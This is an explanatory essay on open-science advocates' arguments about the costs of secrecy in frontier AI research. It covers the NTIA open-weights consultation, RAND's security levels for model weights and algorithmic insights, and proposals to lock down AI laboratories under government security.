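# Open-science and open-source advocates on the costs of secrecy in frontier AI research

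## What advocates say science loses when AI research closes

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Only a few companies build them, and most keep much of the work to themselves, partly for commercial advantage and partly for fear of misuse or theft. Open-science and open-source advocates argue that this secrecy harms science because outsiders cannot check what the companies report, and researchers spend effort rediscovering what somebody already knows. The argument became part of a US policy debate in 2024, when a federal agency asked the public whether the government should restrict the release of powerful models. It has come up again in debates over RAND's advice on protecting models from theft, plans to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people do) under state security, and, in 2026, freely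 downloadable models.

### What a laboratory can share

A laboratory that has trained a model can publish a paper on how it did so, which reveals some of its algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. The laboratory can also release the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model. It decides separately whether to release the training data, code and documentation. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer releases anything else. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation. Developers who keep their weights private usually sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs while the weights stay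 on the company's servers.

Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says AI research became less open around 2020. In a post on his company's site, he recalled that the field had been mostly open and credited that openness for its progress. His example was the Transformer, the neural-network design that Google published and that the "T" in ChatGPT stands for. He wrote that a "myth" that AI was too dangerous to share then took hold, and companies turned to short-term revenue.

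Publication narrowed bit by bit. In the two years after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the developers of comparable models nearly always published their hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns. They shared code and data much less often. Of nine such models, five had no public training code and only one had its full training dataset published. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, called ethical concerns the main reason Google held its language models back, though she granted that this could sound like public relations. Developers later disclosed less about their methods too. Stella Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, described a heavy trend towards withholding essential training details, even among companies that still released their finished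 models.

The critics of closure have interests of their own, mostly public, though the laboratories that favour closure have larger ones. Hugging Face (2025) counted 7 million users and over 1.5 million public models on its platform, so its business depends on a supply of open models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) disclosed holdings in numerous AI companies in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), and called itself a leading investor in open-source developers. EleutherAI, the non-profit that Biderman directs, began in July 2020 as a volunteer effort to make a public copy of GPT-3. It needs models to study and computers to train them on, and her statement asked for public money for both. University scientists are in the same position. Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips by the end of 2024, when leading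 universities had hundreds.

"Closing" AI can mean three different things, though both camps tend to speak of it as a single act. A company may withhold its methods, so that other researchers have to rediscover them. It may withhold its weights, so that outsiders can study the model only through whatever interface the company offers. Or it may secure its methods and weights against theft, which takes nothing from outsiders who never had access but may well slow down its own staff. Companies do not always withhold both methods and weights. OpenAI published much of GPT-3's method but kept the weights, while the companies Biderman complained of released their weights but withheld their methods. Nearly all the evidence that advocates offered in 2024 concerns withheld weights, and it does not automatically apply to the effects of guarding a laboratory against spies.

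### Measuring a model one does not hold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened the consultation for the department in February 2024 and reported in July. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reports 332 comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a digest of many of them, reports 362.

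Hugging Face's main scientific argument in its response to the agency is that researchers cannot reliably check one another's measurements of a commercial model tested through its API. The provider can replace the model at any time. It may also process inputs and outputs, for instance by rewriting the user's prompt, without disclosing enough for anyone to judge the effect. Benchmark scores also shift with small details of how one runs the test. A second researcher who gets a different score therefore cannot tell whether the first made a mistake, the model changed, or some hidden step intervened. A linguist at UC San Diego makes the same complaint in *Open ‘AI’ models are the future*, a post opposing an Anthropic letter on open models, which was not written for the consultation. He argues that scientists who do not control the model are not running controlled experiments, and he calls the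 result "vibe science".

Some measurements require access to a model's weights. To measure a model's energy use, researchers have to run it on hardware they control. Tests for memorised training text, covert bias, or exam questions that leaked into the training data need the model's raw output probabilities or internal activations, which APIs do not always provide. Even where an API would be enough, a local copy makes it easier to develop a test, because doing so takes many trial runs. Hugging Face reported that its researchers developed their bias tests for image generators on models they could run themselves, and only then applied them to commercial systems. Otherwise, researchers have to rely on developers' own evaluations, and developers have sometimes reported results for a different version of a model from the one they sold.

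The company also argued that most of the innovation behind recent AI products came from open and academic research. It cited Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which builds on many public papers, and the largely open-source software that developers use to train models.

Reproducibility depends less on open weights than the conclusion suggests. Hugging Face itself says that API results are unreliable *without extensive documentation* of versions and processing. A provider that froze dated versions, published its processing steps and exposed raw probabilities would meet a good part of the complaint while keeping its weights, though researchers would still have to trust it not to retire the version they had used. The complaints about energy and activations are harder to meet this way. Hugging Face did describe an intermediate option, an isolated virtual machine that gives researchers full access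 to a model's components under secure conditions, but warned that it demands a great deal of computing and staff time. The point about products is the weakest guide to policy, because it establishes that past products drew on published work but not how much later the next ones will arrive if publication stops.

Hugging Face asked for open-weight models "substantially similar" to commercial ones, since findings from an old, small model may not hold for a new, large one. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2024) pointed out that rising costs and secrecy may lengthen the lag between leading models and comparable open ones. If so, open models become less useful to scientists as substitutes for closed models while the closed models become more important to understand.

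### Whether release adds danger

Twenty-one scholars from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere, writing in their personal capacities, gave the consultation its most influential idea. Biderman was among them, so EleutherAI and the academics are not wholly independent sources. The scholars' comment, Stanford HAI (2024), proposed judging open models by marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models and older technology such as search engines already make possible. The test has five parts. For phishing emails, for example, an analyst would have to say who is attacking whom and how, establish what attackers and spam filters can already do, show evidence that open models make phishing worse, ask how well defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

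Few of the studies then in circulation passed. The scholars looked at seven kinds of misuse and found persuasive evidence of added risk for only one, child sexual abuse material. Their own preliminary assessments rated the added risk as considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery and low for automated discovery of software flaws, a judgement about the models of early 2024. They called weights essential to several kinds of research on safety, security and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), but conceded that some of this research also needs the training data and the copies of the model saved during training. Much of the science the advocates want would therefore require fully open models, which most open-weight releases are not.

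The opposing comments were about future models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, accepted in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that current systems were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it argued that no one can reliably determine a model's capabilities before training or rule out unexpected ones afterwards, and that weights cannot be taken back once released. If a marginal-risk study wrongly finds a model safe to release, the mistake therefore cannot be corrected. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) concluded that the weights of high-risk models should not become widely available, and asked for better forecasting of when such models might arrive. Better reproducibility is valuable but does not answer this concern. MIRI's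 reasoning places the burden of proof on those who would irrevocably release a model, whereas the scholars place it on those who would restrict release.

### Research done in public

Two years before the consultation, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) argued in *EleutherAI* for more than access to weights. They wanted "science in the open", meaning research conducted where anyone can watch and join in. Their group works on a chat server that anyone may enter, and nearly all its channels are public. People who happen to be working on the same problem offer advice. They talk freely about half-formed conjectures and failed experiments, which journals seldom print. Newcomers can read a project's whole history before contributing, and the authors had seen people with no research background leading projects within weeks. When members shared a notebook for VQGAN-CLIP, an early program for making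 images from text, outsiders soon produced many improved variants.

Phang and colleagues acknowledged drawbacks to EleutherAI's approach. Volunteers lose interest and deliver late. Richer laboratories can take an idea from the public channels and publish it first without credit, a loss the group decided to accept. The group reviewed major releases for potential harm but could not review every conversation. All of this evidence is testimony from participants, with no comparison group, and some of the benefits may owe as much to enthusiasm in 2020 as to openness. EleutherAI was also unusually open even among its allies. BigScience, the collaboration that built the open model BLOOM, coordinated on an invitation-only workspace, and the German non-profit LAION did much of its work in private channels.

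Biderman told the Senate about Minerva, a language model for mathematics that Google announced in June 2022 but did not let mathematicians use. Academics who worked with Google on Baldur, a formal proof system built on Minerva, lost access when the project ended. EleutherAI set out to reproduce Minerva, and after it released its first mathematical models, academics at more than a dozen universities wrote to say how the models would help their research. This example is better evidence than a general appeal to openness because it shows who went without what. It is also evidence that the loss was partly a delay, which a small non-profit was able to make up. Biderman said organisations told her every month that they would like to share more but held back because the law was unclear. She asked above all for clear rules on copyright and training data, and did not name security as the main obstacle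 to disclosure.

Andreessen Horowitz puts the same concern in terms of competition. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (Casado, 2023), a statement to the Senate forum two months before the consultation opened, the firm's partner Martin Casado warned that a ban on open-source AI would shut out academics who cannot afford to train large models. That warning is consistent with the chip numbers. He also compared open models to peer review, with thousands of people searching the code for flaws, but nobody can read billions of weights line by line as programmers read source code. He wrongly claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of explaining why models reach their conclusions. The following March, the Stanford comment still listed interpretability among the fields that needed weights.

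According to the Open Source Initiative, Andreessen Horowitz's comment to NTIA urged suspicion of sweeping claims about open models, especially from AI companies that want shelter from competition. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, made the same charge against "Big Tech" in The Information. The firm came closest to discussing security in its 2025 filing, which responded to a federal request for ideas on science policy and did not address any plan to secure the laboratories. In that filing, the firm credited open publication with a significant part of AI's recent progress and asked that legitimate security measures not "unnecessarily deter beneficial scientific exchange", but it accepted targeted protections for sensitive research. This is a mild position on laboratory security, and the firm gave no evidence of how much exchange any given measure deters.

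### What NTIA decided

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government not restrict their release for now, but collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the option of acting. It also wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it.

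NTIA accepted much of what the advocates had told it about research. It agreed that open weights let universities and non-profits contribute, help independent groups reproduce results, and had already spurred new benchmarks, and that restrictions could slow work on safety and drive talent abroad. It added qualifications that the advocates tend to leave out. The net benefit may be limited, because researchers also need computing power and training data, and reliance on open models might weaken the incentive to pay for expensive research. Narrow restrictions on particular classes of model would do less harm than broad ones. The agency had no measurements of these effects and relied largely on the comments themselves. Its mandate covered only weights, so it made no finding on whether laboratories should publish their methods or on what protection against theft would cost them.

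### Putting a price on disclosure

Few estimates exist of what publication is worth. One analyst estimated how much a team replicating GPT-3 saved on computing because OpenAI had published the model's hyperparameters. Teams usually find good settings through many small training runs. The analyst put this search at about 16% of the computing bill for a new model of this kind, a weighted average that gave an industry researcher's rough figure of 10% three times the weight of the analyst's own guess of 35%. The analyst then halved the result, since a team without GPT-3's settings could have borrowed from other papers. For a replication costing around $6 million in computing, the estimated saving was about $440,000, with a 90% interval from $68,000 to $1.6 million. EleutherAI took settings from GPT-3 for its GPT-NeoX-20B model because it could not afford its own search, and the analyst guessed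 that this shortened the project by two weeks, with a range from zero to six weeks.

The material OpenAI withheld seems to have mattered more. The analyst guessed that if OpenAI had published its training code, the poorer group behind GPT-NeoX-20B would have finished the model about two months sooner (one to six). Meta, which had more engineers and more experience, would have saved only two weeks on its own copy of GPT-3.

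The dollar figure probably understates the value of publication because it covers only the settings. It leaves out the model's design, the proof that training at such a scale works at all, and every later study that used the paper. It also counts only one replicator, when several teams were at work. On the other hand, the figure rests on two people's judgement of what a search costs, and it measures money saved in catching up rather than in discovering anything new. A commercial rival or a hostile state would have saved the same $440,000.

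The analyst was even more sceptical about weights. The analyst estimated that open copies of GPT-3-class models would at least double the amount of research on such models, but they appeared more than two years after GPT-3, when Google and DeepMind had already built better models. Their release probably did little to speed up the next generation at the leading laboratories, where computing power and skilled engineers were the scarcer inputs.

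## RAND's security levels and what they would ask of researchers

RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, gives the most detailed account of what security against theft would require of a laboratory's own staff. It published a report on protecting weights in 2024 and another on protecting methods in July 2026. It did not write either report as a reply to the open-science camp, and the comments to NTIA came before the final version of the first.

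### Guarding a file

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The report concentrates on weights because a thief who has them needs little else to run the model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

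RAND sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop a stronger attacker than the last. SL1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. SL3 should stop ten professional criminals with up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee. SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which might put a thousand specialists and $1 billion into a single theft over several years. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

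The levels apply only to weights that someone has judged critical to protect. They don't cover models already released, since securing copies of a public file would be pointless. For future models, RAND wrote that the decision to release should depend on whether the risks justify controlling access. A laboratory could therefore secure its most dangerous model at SL4 and publish the weights of the others, so the levels are compatible with much of what the advocates want.

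Inside a lab, the levels mainly change how staff access the model's weights. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3, authorised staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers. RAND's experts disagreed over how many people should have access at all. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought that limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. To get around the dispute, RAND proposed better interfaces, because most work on a model does not require reading the full weights.

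The experts split most sharply over measures at SL4 and SL5 that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. They also disagreed about how much security these measures would add. Some thought SL3 was enough to hold off any attacker, and others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation. If either group is right, the most burdensome measures would add too little security to justify the harm.

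SL3 would also affect outside scientists who test commercial models through an API. It limits how many queries one account may run, because an attacker can work out parts of a model from its answers.

### Why ideas leak

RAND left methods out of its first report partly because they are harder to protect. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, and many people need to know it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, addressed this problem with a matching scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A training recipe may exist simultaneously in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so securing one copy does little to protect the others. Participants in the study's workshop said that something as important as the Transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

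Six of the 44 routes to theft in the new report are specific to ideas. One is an employee leaving for a competitor. Another is elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation, perhaps at a conference dinner, until the researcher gives something away. The workshop participants worried more about such human routes than about hacking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that AI researchers are easier to draw out because their culture encourages open discussion, and that researchers may not know which details are secret. Phang and colleagues had praised the same open discussion at EleutherAI.

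A stolen training method can be worth more than stolen model weights, because it can improve every system the thief builds afterwards. But the thief needs chips, data and engineers to use it, and some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before somebody else finds them. The authors do not say which insights should be kept secret. They call it highly contested whether spreading general improvements does more good or harm, and they accept that a laboratory might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at only the second.

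RAND's own examples of valuable insights are published ones, including the Transformer, the use of human feedback to train chatbots, and the Pile, a public collection of training text that EleutherAI assembled. An advocate of open science could fairly point out that the whole field has these because their creators released them freely. But the list is weak evidence about secrecy in general, since nobody can cite the methods that laboratories have kept secret.

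### One question at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the scale with a fictional example in which Dr. Chen chooses training data at a company. Another team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing needed to train a model. Dr. Chen wants to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data.

Without compartmentalization (limiting each person to the information their work requires), a researcher who needs another team's recipe gets it from a colleague, who pastes it in full into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1 she reads it in the other team's files. At ISL2 she asks through her manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary of how the results vary with the data. At ISL3 the two teams work under codewords. Someone cleared for the recipe writes the summary, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert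 because the teams have never exchanged anything. At ISL4 two people must approve the request. Her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her, and the system tracks any document she writes from it.

At ISL5, a researcher does not know who works on the recipe. Her request for information goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff working in pairs carry it on a removable drive to a handover point.

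Dr. Chen gets an answer in every case, but from ISL2 onwards she never sees the recipe, and at the upper levels a follow-up question would have to go through the same process. The restrictions also limit what a spy can steal. In the open version, a spy who tricks one employee into giving up a password can steal a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. From ISL3, a spy who takes over everything in Dr. Chen's group gets only her summary.

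Other rules would affect researchers even when they had no questions for another team. Each level also includes the requirements in the rows above it.

| Level | Sharing at work | Devices and workplace | Life outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Any logged-in employee can read any team's work | Ordinary company security software | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, at managers' discretion | Central management of phones and laptops; approved browser extensions only | No sensitive material in texts or personal email |
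| ISL3 | Formal compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement | No personal devices or USB drives; limits on screenshots; spot checks; software that looks for unusual behaviour | Background screening for sensitive roles |
| ISL4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights | No Wi-Fi in secure buildings; no AI coding assistants from outside cloud vendors; remote work only from approved offices | Review of papers and posts; travel approval; disclosure of relationships that could expose staff to pressure |
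| ISL5 | Nobody works across the top compartments | No remote work on insights; possibly housing on site | Government clearance or its equivalent; tighter travel limits, with outright bans for some roles |

Under the rule on coding assistants, a laboratory could still run an assistant on its own machines. But an assistant that can read the company's whole codebase may expose one team's secrets to another, so the compartments would have to apply to it too.

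### Collaboration

Open-science advocates appear not to have answered either RAND report directly. Hugging Face's *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) came after the first report and credited open systems and open science with helping AI meet the highest security standards, but it answered a government request for ideas. Four days after the second report, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* defended the release of weights, a separate issue from security inside a laboratory. The advocates' views on collaboration therefore have to be inferred from their arguments about publication and release.

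The argument about the costs of secrecy applies poorly to the lowest levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe ISL1 and ISL2 as ordinary good practice with a "minimal operational burden", which many laboratories may already follow. Encrypting laptops and closing the accounts of people who leave do not slow science, but need-to-know sharing may. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call ISL2 a meaningful departure from the open sharing of knowledge at many organisations, which is hard to reconcile with a minimal burden. A security team counts the time that Dr. Chen's request takes, but an advocate would also count the flaw she might have spotted had she read the recipe, a loss nobody could record.

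Twenty experts took part in the 2026 study, and RAND's breakdown of their expertise lists one for AI research and one for AI safety. Nearly all the others specialised in security or espionage. They were well placed to judge what prevents theft, and they largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, but most of the people who judged the burden "minimal" would not bear it themselves.

There is little dispute that secrecy hampers research at the highest security levels, as the advocates argue. RAND expects noticeable constraints at ISL3, though no more than defence contractors already accept, and describes ISL4 and ISL5 as a fundamentally different way of operating. It considers the ban on working across compartments especially hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. RAND also expects security to conflict more with productivity when protecting insights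 than when protecting weights, since the restrictions have to cover people and conversations as well as files.

RAND's experts generally did not dispute the need for strong security or the burden it would impose. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the disruption in a particular organisation. Some specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against a hostile state. The advocates can say that people who want tight security concede that it is burdensome, but this does not support their further claim that the burden is too great.

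Nobody has measured how much RAND's security levels would slow research, and RAND did not estimate it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, mentioned a 10% slowdown in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he urged companies to protect algorithmic secrets as well as weights, but he used the figure only as an illustration. A contributor to the defence website War on the Rocks recalled seeing AI research suffer in a place that restricted outside collaboration, and named Apple as a company whose secrecy had held it back. That is one person's experience, and it concerns being cut off from outsiders. A laboratory could publish nothing and still let its own teams talk freely, as Dr. Chen's does at ISL1.

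RAND leaves each laboratory to weigh these drawbacks for itself. Sella Nevo, who led the first report and co-wrote the second, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposing a national programme to reach SL5 that would cover personnel and buildings as well as hardware and software. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility and stop leaving it to private business judgement. Officials would then be deciding how much lost research to accept, with no figure for how much would be lost.

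### Hiring

The best-known statement that openness helps recruitment comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, before the laboratory moved away from openness. In a 2016 message reproduced on Willison's blog (2024), he wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". But he was mainly arguing for sharing less later. He feared that someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use published work to build an unsafe AI, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science" as the technology came closer. He wrote this eight years before RAND's first report, and was discussing publication, not security rules. His remark is good evidence that the founders of a young laboratory expected openness to attract scientists, but not that an established laboratory needs openness to recruit them.

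The laboratories have since become much more secretive, yet they still hire leading scientists. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that they are drawing so many professors and students away from universities that society may lose the expertise to govern what they build. If secrecy about methods repelled researchers as strongly as the advocates suggest, researchers should be moving from the laboratories to universities instead. But high pay and access to large computers may outweigh their dislike of secrecy. The researchers joining the laboratories have also accepted limits on what they publish, which are much less demanding than having to live beside the office or ask permission to travel.

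Nationality is the more serious obstacle. ISL5 would limit the most protected insights to people cleared under one country's system, such as "cleared U.S. persons", and would not allow them to be routinely shared with foreign staff. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a 2025 commentary on a possible Manhattan Project for AI, reported that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. The figure comes from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank on China, which defined the top tier as roughly the best 20% and assigned researchers to countries by where they earned their first degree.

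The figure classifies researchers by where they earned their first degree, not by birthplace or citizenship. A Tsinghua graduate who is now an American citizen counts as Chinese but could still apply for a clearance, while a Chinese citizen with a first degree from an American college counts as American but normally could not, because US clearances are generally only for citizens. Even for those who may apply, a standard government check can take months or years, and AI Frontiers suggested that investigators might never be able to complete one for a large fraction of the people such a project would want. The figure also doesn't describe any particular laboratory's staff, so it doesn't show how many of a laboratory's researchers ISL5 would shut out, but it does suggest that the number would be large enough to matter.

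Some researchers who could work under these rules might refuse to. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work at a startup instead. Nevo replied in the same article that SL5 does not require a whole organisation to work inside a secure facility. He said most work in a laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. He accepted that most people in those groups would be unhappy about it.

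This is a good answer for weights, but it is harder to give for methods, which RAND had not yet covered when Nevo spoke. An engineer can improve a product without reading the weights, but the people who need to know the best training methods are the researchers who invent them. A laboratory could limit ISL5 to a few compartments, but the researchers inside would be the ones its rivals most want to hire.

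## The call to lock down the labs and build AGI under government

Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security would slow AI research, but he wanted it anyway. In *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, he argued that companies might build AGI by about 2027, that AI would soon afterwards take over AI research, and that the country holding the resulting superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would have a decisive military advantage. He wrote that nearly all progress in frontier methods happened inside companies that had already stopped publishing, and that academia was "surprisingly irrelevant". If that is right, most of the burden of tighter security would fall on the laboratories' own staff.

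### A lead measured in computing power

In 2024 Aschenbrenner worried more about methods than about weights. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold, or half an order of magnitude, each year. Because these gains multiply, a country that kept two to four years of methods to itself would have a lead that rivals could match only with 10 to 100 times as much computing. He guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold, an effect that one year of leaked methods would cancel.

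The estimate assumes that the rival makes no discoveries of its own. If a Chinese laboratory independently worked out two of those four years of gains, the hundredfold lead would shrink to tenfold. Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fall far behind the leading closed ones. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, a forum post from 2025, pointed out that this was not happening and cited an estimate that open models trailed by about a year. The gap has narrowed since. He could reply that the secrets leaked, as he had warned, but other laboratories may simply have had the same ideas, which security cannot prevent.

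Aschenbrenner thought private companies could improve their security considerably, for instance by copying secretive hedge funds, but could not keep out a determined state. He relied mainly on an unnamed security expert, who thought that even after a private crash programme in security, China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if that were its first priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the odds below 10%. A government can vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison. Aschenbrenner wanted data centres with no outside connection, all researchers working in rooms built for classified material, constant monitoring, and less freedom to leave. These measures resemble RAND's highest security levels, but he would apply them to the whole research staff, whereas Nevo would limit the strictest rules to small groups.

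He had two answers to the complaint that tighter security would slow the laboratories down. First, he argued that no company will accept a 10% slowdown alone, because it would fall behind its competitors, but if all of them accept it, the country can advance at 90% of its pace and keep that progress as a lead over China. That is better than moving at full speed and having no lead because spies have stolen everything. Second, he expected the government to impose a crackdown eventually, and thought laboratories that had tightened security step by step would lose less time than those that had to do it all at once.

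### Two proposals for a national project

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its first recommendation. The commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, approved the report unanimously. Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue.

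The recommendation contains no rules on secrecy, clearances or publication. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He cited both the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as models. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, suggested faster permits for data centres as one example of what such a partnership might do. Critics who attack the commission for wanting a secret laboratory are therefore inferring much of that from the name "Manhattan Project".

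*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is mainly about security. Harris and Harris spent a year asking how a national project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them about a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work. They wanted a new data centre designed for security from the start, and warned that American data centres depend on Chinese components that could hide surveillance equipment. They left open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories or hire them as contractors, and admitted that their recommendations would be expensive and disruptive.

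Some of their evidence is public, including a Google engineer's theft of AI trade secrets and a Chinese group's theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key. The more alarming claims, such as insiders' reports that states were regularly stealing model weights, come from unnamed sources, and parts of the text are blacked out. The public cases show that spies sometimes succeed, but not what share of the laboratories' methods China has, and the case for accepting a slowdown depends heavily on that share.

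Harris and Harris also printed a dissent from a former OpenAI researcher. He guessed that the company understood the danger perfectly well, but would lose the race if it slowed down for security and would suffer little if it carried on at the same pace. He acknowledged that this was speculation, but Aschenbrenner described the same commercial pressure.

### No such project by late 2026

The US government has announced no programme to build AGI itself or to bring the laboratories' research under state security, although the names of several initiatives suggest otherwise. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites the remark as one example of how far the nuclear comparison has spread. That November President Trump ordered the Energy Department and the national laboratories to begin the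 Genesis Mission, which Fortune (2025) described as a digital platform for the nation's scientific data, with companies and universities as partners. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects by July 2026. The mission's purpose is to use AI in science, and it brings universities into the work, which is nearly the opposite of a lockdown.

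In October 2026 Trump appointed four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The name follows an order he had signed days earlier replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and does not mean that the Force is building a superintelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force coordinates the government's dealings with companies and other groups, and has no budget or statutory authority. Several leading companies had also signed a one-page safety accord with Trump that carries no penalties.

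Public ownership is separate from locking down the labs, since a government could own half of OpenAI without changing who may read its code. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI firms for a public fund. It also reported an order asking companies to submit new models voluntarily for a 30-day review. A classified project might exist without any public trace, but Aschenbrenner predicted one too large to hide. He expected it by 2027 or 2028, so his forecast has not yet failed.

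### Andreessen's Swiss cheese

Aschenbrenner supported his claims about poor security by quoting Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen had written the passage three months before the essay, in an argument with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had asked whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project.

Andreessen answered by asking readers to assume, for the sake of discussion, that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943. On that assumption, OpenAI should have had strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed that China was downloading the laboratories' research every night. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes him as saying the obvious conclusion was that the government must nationalise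 OpenAI immediately.

Andreessen was arguing by reduction to absurdity. His next post, reproduced in Confino (2024), *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, began "Of course every part of this is absurd." He wrote that AI "isn't nukes, it's math", that companies of any size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to pursue it, and that nobody should nationalise AI companies, formally or in effect. The excerpt in *Situational Awareness* omits the first post's opening assumption and this follow-up, so a reader could easily mistake Andreessen for a supporter of state security.

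Andreessen probably believed that the laboratories were easy to steal from. His argument against Khosla works only if their security is far below what a weapons project would need, and Elon Musk replied that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. But Andreessen presented the nightly downloads as his own assumption, so although Aschenbrenner is quoting someone well known, the quotation isn't evidence that they happen.

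### Whether the secrets can be kept

Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, thinks secrecy is futile. According to *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z's summary of an episode posted in April, he believes that Google and OpenAI employ too many Chinese nationals ever to have kept secrets from China, and that closed models only walled off American innovation. He was criticizing the Biden administration's AI policy, and the summary does not mention Aschenbrenner.

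This is doubtful as history. The Biden administration's own consultation ended with NTIA recommending no restrictions on open weights, and the companies had closed their models before it began. A researcher's nationality also does not show that they have passed anything on. Horowitz is more convincing about whom closure harms. A laboratory that publishes nothing and has poor security keeps its methods from American universities but loses them to foreign governments that spy on it. Aschenbrenner noticed this too, joking that the laboratories were sharing their advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. He wanted better security, while Horowitz concludes that the laboratories might as well open up.

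Aschenbrenner thought security measures could work because, although many employees may know the general idea of a breakthrough, only dozens at a given laboratory need to know how to carry it out. The laboratory could vet and monitor those people. He pointed to trading firms such as Jane Street, whose employees could give away the firm's edge in an hour's conversation but evidently do not. This is a good example of keeping secrets from competitors, but it is weaker evidence that a laboratory could keep them from an intelligence service that can threaten people's families.

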